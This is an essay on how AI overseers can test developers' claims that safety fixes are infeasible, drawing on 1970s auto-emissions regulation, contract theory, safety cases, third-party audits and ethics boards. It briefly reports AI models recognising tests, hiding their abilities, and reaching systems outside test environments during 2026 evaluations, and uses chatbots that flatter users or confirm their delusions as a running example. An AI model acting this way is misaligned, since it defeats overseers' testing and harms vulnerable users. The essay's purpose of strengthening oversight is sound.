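This result is worse for the burden-of-proof view than the Act's wording would suggest. Congress required the applicant to establish that the technology was unavailable. But once the companies had presented evidence that looked adequate, the regulator needed engineers to answer it with an analysis that would survive in court.

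### The second decision and the problem of Chrysler

Ruckelshaus held more than two weeks of new hearings and gave a second decision on 11 April 1973, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). This time his staff ran about a quarter of a million calculations to find out which cars they could be 95% confident would pass. They concluded that General Motors could meet the 1975 limits with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none. The industry total was about 66%, which Ruckelshaus thought was too low to meet basic demand for cars.

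He granted the suspension mainly for a different reason. Nobody had ever mass-produced these catalysts, and he feared that making ten million of them in the first year could stop assembly lines. He said he might have discounted this concern if the carmakers alone had raised it. But two companies that made catalysts or their components raised it too, even though they stood to lose sales from a delay. An overseer can notice that a witness is testifying against its own interest without knowing engineering.

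Ruckelshaus made the suspension conditional on interim limits. In California, which accounted for about a tenth of national car sales, the limits would require catalysts on all ordinary cars. The limits for the rest of the country were looser but still about 50% below those for 1974.

Good faith was the hardest condition to apply, because it meant judging directly whether a company had been unwilling. Engelhard, a catalyst supplier, testified that Chrysler had refused to buy its catalysts, partly because Engelhard had told the EPA in 1972 that the technology was nearly ready. Ruckelshaus subpoenaed six volumes of Chrysler's internal documents. Per dollar of sales, Chrysler had spent about a third as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors. It had tested the endurance of its preferred type of catalyst on nine cars, all using Engelhard's, but then signed up another supplier whose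 catalysts of that type it had never tried on a car. Ruckelshaus found that price had been a dominant influence on this choice, although the difference was about $5 per car, and that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money.

Even so, he concluded "with serious reservations" that Chrysler had acted in good faith. A finding of bad faith could have closed the company down in 1975 and put large numbers of innocent people out of work, so he wanted a very high degree of certainty before making one. The Act allowed a suspension only if he found that Chrysler had made good faith efforts, but he gave the company the benefit of the doubt. The penalty was too severe for him to use, and an AI regulator whose only sanction is to take a popular chatbot away from hundreds of millions of people would probably face the same difficulty. Smaller penalties, such as fines that grow with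 each month of delay, would be easier to impose.

### What the carmakers then achieved

No 1974 car had a catalyst, but more than 80% of 1975 cars did, and by 1980 all new cars did, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Ruckelshaus had expected most 1975 models sold outside California to have no catalyst, because he thought the industry might not be able to make enough. The risk that decided the case therefore seems to have been smaller than he and the companies believed. But a manufacturer runs less risk if it can go back to selling cars without catalysts when a factory breaks down.

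The companies did not meet the original timetable. Congress and the EPA postponed the limits several more times, and the 1970 Act's limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide did not apply nationwide until the 1980 and 1981 model years. The Act also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. In early 1975 a vice-president of General Motors described the three-way converter, which controls all three pollutants at once, as "a theoretical possibility". Dexter reports that in 1976 a Volvo with a three-way converter met the original 1976 limits in certification tests. The Volvo had a four-cylinder engine, and engineers still had to adapt the system to the larger engines in most American cars.

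The carmakers were therefore partly right about 1975 but wrong about the longer term. Their claims were about what nobody yet knew how to do, and they went out of date within a few years, largely because catalyst makers and foreign rivals kept working on the problem. The one-year limit on the suspension suited such claims because each company had to make its case again.

### A model of difficulty and effort

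The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied the general form of this problem. In a 1986 paper, *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, they considered a regulator who pays a company to carry out a project and can see only what the project cost in the end. In its simplest form their model is

observed cost = inherent difficulty − effort

Suppose a project costs 30 million. It may have been a 40 million task on which the managers saved 10 million by working hard, or a 30 million task on which they saved nothing. The regulator sees only the 30 million. If it reimburses whatever the company spends, the managers have no reason to make an effort. If it pays a fixed price, they will make the effort, but the price has to be high enough for a company with a hard task, and a company with an easy one will keep the difference.

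Laffont and Tirole showed that the regulator does better by offering the company a choice of contracts. One contract pays a fixed price, so the company keeps everything it saves. The other reimburses much of the cost but leaves little profit. A company that knows its task is easy prefers the fixed price, and a company with a hard task prefers the reimbursement, so the regulator learns from the choice what it could not have learned by asking. The regulator has to pay for this information. The company with the easy task could pretend that its task was hard and put in less effort, so the fixed price must leave it at least as well off as pretending would.

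An AI overseer usually doesn't pay the developer, but it can offer other terms. In an invented example, a state wants chatbots to stop confirming users' delusions and gives two developers the same choice. Each can fix the problem within a month and avoid an inspection, or take an eighteen-month extension during which inspectors read its documents and question its staff, at a cost to the company of 10 million. The quick fix would cost the first developer 2 million, so it chooses the fix. It would cost the second 40 million, so it chooses the extension. The state can tell the two developers apart without knowing either cost, as long as it sets the cost of the extension somewhere between them.

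The separation fails if the terms are wrong:

| Change to the example | Developer whose fix costs 2 million | Developer whose fix costs 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | Quick fix | Extension |
| Delay earns each developer 9 million, so the extension costs only 1 million on balance | Extension | Extension |
| The extension costs 50 million | Quick fix | Quick fix, or leaves the market |
| Nobody checks the fix, and a sham fix costs 1 million | Sham fix | Sham fix |

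For chatbots, the most likely case may be that delay is profitable, since a flattering product can keep people talking longer. This resembles what happened in 1972 and 1973, when a suspension cost a carmaker little beyond the hearings, and General Motors applied for one even though the EPA later estimated that nearly all its cars could pass.

The case of the sham fix shows that even an overseer who cannot measure how difficult a fix is must be able to measure its result. Without inspection, Volkswagen would have chosen a quick fix.

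The table leaves out two further problems. The first is that a developer may expect the state to demand a harder change next year if it admits that this one was easy, which gives it a reason to choose the extension even at a loss. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Laffont and Tirole found in later work that it makes separation much harder unless the regulator can commit itself in advance. The second is that a change may be hard now because the developer made too little effort earlier. On the EPA's figures, Chrysler could not meet the 1975 limits with any of its cars, but it had also spent much less than its rivals on trying. A choice of terms would have correctly identified Chrysler's task as hard and then rewarded the company with more time. Ruckelshaus had to read the company's minutes to find out why the task was hard.

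### Safety cases and approval before release

An overseer can require a developer to prove either that it cannot comply, as carmakers had to under the Clean Air Act, or that its product is safe. Under the second requirement, the developer may not sell the product without that proof, and infeasibility is no defence. If nobody knows how to make a chatbot safe for children, the developer may not offer it to children, and the overseer never has to decide whether the developer could have done better.

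The usual document for this purpose is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Nuclear and aviation regulators have relied on safety cases for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most advanced AI models. A safety case sets out the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

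Buhl and colleagues wrote mainly about catastrophes. One of their sample objectives is that a system should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people. A safety case about flattery, again with invented details, might have the objective that the chatbot confirms a delusional belief in at most two of a thousand test conversations. The scope is adult accounts and conversations of up to 200 messages. The developer argues that training has made such replies rare and that a filter catches most of the rest, and it submits test results for both as evidence. A reviewer who knows a little about chatbots would notice the limit of 200 messages, because some of the people described in the Attorneys General's letter had talked to chatbots for weeks.

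Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, accept a similar requirement. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, they must send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider its most serious risks acceptable.

A regulator can combine a safety case with approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and may not release it until the regulator has reviewed the results and approved it. Using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argued in *An FDA for AI?* that testing and the power to refuse strengthen each other. A company tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also has a reason to be candid, because it will need approval for its next product. California had this kind of power over Volkswagen, which confessed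 only when it needed certificates for its next models.

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that the approach would transfer easily to AI. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour at any time by editing the system prompt, so a regulator would have to decide which edits make it a new product. Drug regulators also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have standard ways to measure them. The possible harms from AI are much less settled. A drug company can hardly run a trial in secret, because it needs hospitals and patients, whereas a developer can test a model without telling anyone.

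*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based largely on how the US certifies aircraft, tries to address some of these difficulties by starting earlier. A developer would need permission before training any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. This would stop the developer from choosing its tests after seeing the results. But someone on the regulator's side would have to negotiate the list, and the proposal names writing complete requirements and reliable experiments among its main challenges.

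American pesticide law offers a more modest version that may suit chatbots better. To suspend a pesticide, the EPA must first present evidence of a hazard, and the manufacturer then bears the ultimate burden of proving that the product is safe, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976). Under a similar rule for AI, a state would first have to show that a chatbot produced dangerous replies, which officials can often do with an ordinary account. Only then would the developer have to prove its case. Developers would not have to disprove every complaint, and small companies would not have to pay for a full safety case when their product has given no sign of trouble.

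### "Technically feasible" and "reasonably practicable"

Many laws already excuse a company from part of a duty if it cannot comply, and the wording determines which kinds of infeasibility count.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The phrase sounds purely technical, but the article also tells providers to take account of costs and of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A company can therefore argue that a method is too expensive as well as that it doesn't work. The reference to the state of the art makes it harder for a company to plead its own backwardness. If three rivals can mark their images reliably, a fourth that never tried would find it difficult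 to call the task infeasible. The article does not say who has to prove feasibility, and in a dispute that could matter more than the definition. (British ministers used the same phrase in 2023 to reassure the makers of encrypted messaging apps.)

British workplace safety law puts the burden of proof on the employer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret this phrase with a test from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), under which an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in *R v Davies* (2002), even though the case was criminal, partly because the facts would be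 within the defendant's own knowledge. That reason is the central argument of the burden-of-proof view, and British prosecutors have relied on it for decades.

A clause like section 40 would help an overseer most when a developer says "we cannot" but means "it would cost too much". The developer would have to produce its cost estimate, and the overseer could compare it with the harm. A related rule in European data protection law requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies. This rule bears on the dispute over correcting personal data in ChatGPT.

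The US attorneys general don't have this advantage in most of their cases, because the burden of proof is on the state. They could ask their legislatures for a clause that shifts the burden, or write one into a settlement. Procurement offices are in a better position, because a buyer can refuse to sign until the seller proves its claims.

### Who reads the proof

Critics object that a burden of proof is useful only if someone can tell good proof from bad. The rule penalises a developer for missing evidence but does much less about misleading evidence, and a company that has to submit proof has a strong incentive to make it look convincing.

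The carmakers' evidence about catalyst failures shows the danger. They told the EPA that catalysts broke down in large numbers during testing, and Chrysler claimed failure rates of up to 40%. The EPA's engineers found that the companies had often counted any physical damage as a failure, whether or not the catalyst still cleaned the exhaust. Chrysler submitted a picture of a badly melted catalyst that a lawyer working alone would have thought was ruined, but it still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide.

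A safety case can fail to prevent an accident if nobody reads it carefully. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left many of the listed hazards unresolved, that the independent adviser had approved the work without properly checking it, and that most of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. They also list limited capacity to review safety cases among the main obstacles to using them in AI.

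The judges in *International Harvester* disagreed about what a reviewer without technical training should do. The majority read the EPA's analysis in detail, while admitting their "diffidence" and noting that judges had no scientific aides. They found the strange deterioration factor, which any careful reader could have questioned once somebody had pointed it out. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but refused to judge the engineering, writing that he didn't know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" and similar matters to say whether the EPA's statistics were valid. He wanted courts to insist on a fair procedure in which informed opponents could question an agency's method before the agency made its decision.

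Bazelon's approach is attractive for overseers who aren't engineers, but it depends on informed opponents. The EPA had catalyst makers, who knew the technology and had money at stake. An AI regulator could call on companies that sell filters or age checks, on rival developers and on academics. These witnesses would need to see the developer's evidence, which developers are likely to call confidential, and some would exaggerate what their own products can do. An official could allow for the exaggeration much as Ruckelshaus did, by giving more weight to witnesses who testify against their own interest.

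Moving the burden of proof to the developer reduces what an overseer has to know. If a model is too flattering, an official has to check whether the developer tried the obvious fixes, such as a new system prompt, and whether its tests resemble the conversations that caused the harm. She no longer has to work out how the developer might fix the model. The interactional expertise described earlier is probably enough for these checks, though not for rerunning the tests.

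The history of drug approval suggests how much one expert reviewer can matter. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, although a company could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 an application for thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the agency who was a physician with a doctorate in pharmacology. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but the law did not require her to prove it was harmful. She could see what was missing from the manufacturer's studies and repeatedly told the company that its evidence was inadequate, which kept the drug off the American market until doctors in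 Europe and Australia discovered the harm.

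## The view that accredited auditors should do the checking

Supporters of this view want private firms, licensed by the state, to examine AI developers. These examinations are called third-party audits because the auditor is neither the developer nor the regulator. Frances Kelsey worked for the government, but someone with her skills could also work for such a firm. The 42 attorneys general asked for independent audits in their letter, and during 2026 California, Illinois and the White House all gave outside auditors some role.

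The first argument for auditors is that specialists are scarce and most overseers need them only occasionally. Suppose five evaluators take a month to test one chatbot. If each of the 42 states and territories hired two evaluators, they would need 84 people in total. Each pair could finish about five tests a year, too few to cover the thirteen companies that received the letter. One firm with 22 evaluators could test all thirteen chatbots every quarter and give every state the same results. It could also match AI companies' salaries, because civil service pay scales wouldn't apply to it.

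Auditors who examine several developers can also compare them. If a company says that a filter against delusional replies would take eighteen months, an auditor who has watched three rivals build one in six weeks will ask why the company needs so much longer. Auditors can read material that a company won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. An official who relies on an auditor still has to judge whether the auditor is competent and honest, but she can do much of that from the auditor's record.

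### Regulatory markets and an industry body

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed going further than audits. A government would choose an outcome and license private companies to regulate developers to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these companies, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any private regulator that fell short. Clark and Hadfield hoped this market would attract money and talent that public agencies cannot. They distinguished it from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, chooses the outcome.

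For chatbots, a state might limit how often a model may confirm delusional beliefs in a set of test conversations. One private regulator might require a particular filter, and another might review each developer's training data. The state would not need to judge which method was better, but it would have to run the tests itself or pay someone other than the private regulators to run them. Otherwise the regulators would be assessing their own work, and a developer could choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledged in the later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that such markets would not work in all circumstances. Flattery may be a difficult case until there is an agreed way to measure it.

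A second proposal would replace the competing auditors with a single industry body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, sets examinations, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and supervises it. An AI version could use developers' fees to hire engineers, and no developer could escape a strict inspector by switching to another.

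However, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body would depend on perhaps half a dozen large developers for nearly all its money and much of its knowledge, which makes capture more likely. Inspectors can also miss serious problems when their remit is too narrow. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed the enormous fraud he ran from the same firm, partly because it went through an investment advice business over which they had little authority.

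### Assurance levels

An "audit" can mean a week of typing questions into a chatbot or a year of work inside the company, and an official who isn't an engineer may not know which she has been given. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses this problem with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

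At level 1, auditors examine a system with limited time and access, much as outside testers already do for the largest developers. At higher levels they see more, examine the organisation as well as its models, and rely less on what the company tells them. Level 4 calls for continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which could make it strong enough to support a treaty between states. The institute recommended level 1 as the general baseline and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

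The audit level an overseer needs depends on the claim. A level 1 audit could count how often a chatbot confirms delusions, but it could not confirm a developer's claim that it tried and failed to retrain the model. For that, auditors would need to see the training records and be confident that the company had not left out the attempts that worked. A company can also cheat on a level 1 audit, as Volkswagen did for years on the equivalent emissions tests for its diesels.

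### What California and Illinois enacted

California came close to creating something like a regulatory market. Early drafts of its Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a defence if someone sued over an injury. A later draft reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, another draft would have set up a state commission to write audit standards, including advanced ones for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum.

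None of this survived into the law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. That law requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", but the agency decides how much is sufficient. An auditor may take payment from the developer at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. If a developer does and somebody later sues the developer, the court may take the audit into account but need not accept its conclusions.

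The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029 nobody may sell a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state, and the audit team must have the knowledge and skills for the job, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law treats licensed accountants as meeting this requirement if they follow their own profession's standards. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it would address a chatbot's flattery only if some state law did.

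One clause of AB 1405 could help with infeasibility claims because it requires the auditor to describe, where appropriate, any measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. An attorney general who later obtained the report would have an outsider's list of things the company could have done. The auditor must also disclose any material gaps in its access. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so officials may have to subpoena it.

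Illinois is the first state to make audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and from 2028 developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, or at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, and $3 million for each later one. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The summary lists independence as a requirement for auditors, but no licence or examination.

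Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification, since the laws in California and New York rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. But Illinois developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic" risks, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, and the audit only checks whether they have complied. If a developer commits in its framework to testing whether its models help with biological weapons before each release, the auditor can find out whether it ran the tests. A developer can pass every audit with a chatbot that flatters users, even one that tells them they are prophets, if its framework doesn't cover flattery.

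### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the companies agreed to: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own.

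The first layer covers the "capabilities and alignment" of models, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Alignment could include a model's values, but the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls work as the company intends.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so they can investigate more deeply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit them, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an outsider might need such access. Testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, when the company may already have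 been using it internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which testers can't see by questioning the model, and some models can recognise a test. Apollo was seeking this kind of work itself, but its argument also applies to developers' claims that something can't be done. If a developer says that training against flattery damaged its model, an embedded evaluator could look up the experiment and ask the engineers who ran it.

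Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Six METR staff received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. The company can ask it to remove information such as sensitive customer data, but METR may disclose this publicly. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

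OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Whichever account is right, embedded evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

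| Measure | Who chooses and pays | Qualifications | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | State designation, based on expertise and independence | Risks of an AI system; controls needed to comply with state law |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the audited company | State registration; a team with the necessary skills | Controls needed to comply with state law |
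| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Independence | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework |
| White House accord | The developer chooses; no rule on payment | Independence | Whether the developer's controls work as intended |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses; funding varies | Anthropic asks for expertise in advanced models and independence, with no shares in the company | Risks, incidents and safety practices |

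None of these measures requires an auditor to assess whether a model's values are the right ones. They mostly cover catastrophes, so an attorney general who wants to know whether a chatbot could be made to flatter people less would have to commission a separate audit.

### Payment by the audited company

In every row of the table the developer chooses the auditor, and in most it also pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Let *f* be the income an auditor would lose by failing a client, *V* the value of its licence, and *q* the chance that somebody exposes a false pass and the state withdraws the licence. Leniency is profitable when *f* is greater than *qV*. If *f* is 2 million and *V* is 20 million, *q* must be above 10% for honesty to be more profitable. The temptation is greater in a market with so few large developers, because one client may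 provide a third of an auditor's income.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, measured how much auditors misreport when the companies they check hire them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had another team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

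California's laws include some weaker protections. AB 1405 bars auditors from examining their own work or negotiating for a job with a company while they audit it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. Neither law has the state assign auditors or hold their fees.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, has drawn the same objection. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on Anthropic's fees, but a consultant may also be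 lenient with a partner whose products it sells. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, and in 2000 Enron paid it more for other services than for the audit.

Non-profits that use their own money avoid this problem, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with some of them, but they depend on donors and on the developer's willingness to give them access. A levy on all developers, with a public body assigning the auditors, would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. A state could set up such a system without hiring engineers, though it would need somebody to recheck the audits.

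### Too few auditors

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, as saying of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. His firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. METR is also working with OpenAI and has investigated incidents at both companies.

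Moving specialists from public agencies to private firms does not create more of them. Supporters reply that compulsory audits will increase the supply, because people train for jobs they expect to exist. Illinois gave developers and auditors about eighteen months between the signing of its law and the first audit year. Some of the work is also easier than METR's, since many more people can measure a model's flattery than can judge whether it is hiding its abilities.

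The danger is that firms without the skills will meet the demand first. Large accounting firms can recruit quickly and know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, which is most of what the Illinois law asks for. They may be much worse at noticing that the procedures were wrong. California's registration won't begin until 2029, a year after the Illinois audits. The responsible agency estimated that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under a 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That would pay 40 to 80 engineers at the top salary the EU's AI Office has advertised.

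### Auditors' own mistakes

Auditors can also cause harm. In 2026 Meta and Google each linked incidents during the testing of their models to Irregular, a private firm that evaluates AI systems for developers. Meta's disclosure was one of several that year, including others from OpenAI and Anthropic, about models under test reaching systems outside the test environment. Developers have some interest in pointing to a contractor, so their accounts don't settle how much of the responsibility was Irregular's.

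The incidents are relevant to one of the main arguments for auditors. If a few specialists serve many clients, one firm's mistake in how it sets up its tests or what it measures can affect all its clients at once. For example, a firm might test for flattery using only short conversations.

SB 813 addresses part of this problem by requiring the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend an auditor's designation. Under AB 1405, a firm that built a test environment for a developer could not then audit that environment's security. But audits of a model's ability to hack, which most need a secure environment, may fall outside both laws if the developer commissions them for its own purposes.

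An auditor can also do what the rules require and still miss the harm. From 1997 the German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French breast implant maker that had hired it. The manufacturer filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. Government inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty under the rules then in force to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU law now requires unannounced audits of such manufacturers.

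## The view that values are a matter for ethics boards

An auditor can check whether a developer keeps its own rules, but somebody has to decide what those rules should be. Supporters of this view say this is a moral question that engineers have no special authority to answer. They would give it to an ethics board, a group that advises on or decides ethical questions about a company's AI and often includes few engineers. On this view, the attorneys general did not need to know how to train a chatbot before telling developers how a chatbot should treat people.

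When a lonely user begins to treat a chatbot as a friend, an engineer can measure how often the chatbot encourages this, and a psychologist can study what happens to such users later. But their results can't settle whether a company should be allowed to sell companionship to lonely people, or how far it should restrict most adults to protect the few who come to harm. The political scientist Robert Dahl similarly argued in 1985 that decisions about nuclear weapons rest on moral judgements as well as technical ones, and that specialists have no better claim than other citizens to make the moral ones.

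Supporters also object that when a company calls a moral choice technical, people outside the company never hear about the choice and so can't challenge it. For example, a team that rewards a model for thumbs-up clicks has decided that pleasing the user is good, though the team may think it has only picked a convenient source of data. Claims that something is infeasible can also contain hidden moral choices. A developer that says a less flattering chatbot would be "less useful" may have assumed that a useful chatbot is one people keep talking to. A board could challenge that assumption without knowing any machine learning.

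The best precedent for this view comes from embryo research. In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. One member, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, explained the early stages of growth to the others. In 1984 the committee recommended that nobody keep an embryo for research beyond 14 days, shortly before the first trace of the body's main axis appears. Biologists could say when that happens, but not whether it is the right point to stop. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990 and created an authority to license the research. By law its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those professions must hold at least a third but fewer than half of the other seats.

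Dividing the work this way is harder for AI. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the moral and technical parts of the problem affect each other, because the way developers build a system influences which values they can put into it. For example, a training method that reduces everything to a single score suits trade-offs better than absolute prohibitions. Gabriel also thought the goal should be principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. This is a problem for company ethics boards, because a developer that picks its own advisers hasn't shown that anyone else would accept their principles.

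### What a board can do

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six duties a company could give a board: advising the directors, overseeing model releases, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting the company's ethical principles, and protecting whistleblowers. Interpreting a principle such as Google's "be socially beneficial" is mostly moral work. Assessing risks is more technical, and board members might even try to get around a model's safety filter themselves.

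Schuett and colleagues doubt that most boards could do all of this. Reviewing a company's risk management takes specific expertise that most members won't have, and more time than a part-time board can give. A weak board could do harm, because the company's own teams may check less carefully if they think the board is checking too. They recommend that most boards have a mixture of technical, ethical and legal expertise.

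A board's power depends largely on its legal form. A company can set up an external board as a separate organisation and sign a contract that makes the board's decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues note that even then the board can't force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. Management can simply disband an internal board. In 2023 the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which could overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

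Internal boards can learn what a company is doing more easily than external boards, which see only public information and whatever the company shares. The company can also delay documents or bury the important part in a long one. Schuett and colleagues suggest that boards cross-check several sources, including trusted employees, internal auditors and outside specialists. Cross-checking takes time and money. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, held two official board meetings a year and paid each member $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million.

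### What happened to the boards

The best-known boards and trusts differ more in their powers than in how much their members know.

| Body | Members' fields | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | AI research, mathematics, economics, philosophy, diplomacy, defence technology, politics | Nothing |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Law, computer science, AI policy, civil liberties, community work | Nothing |
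| DeepMind Health's independent reviewers | Medicine, patient safety, politics, government technology, investment | Nothing, but it could hire experts and publish |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Psychology, child development, public health, computing | Nothing |
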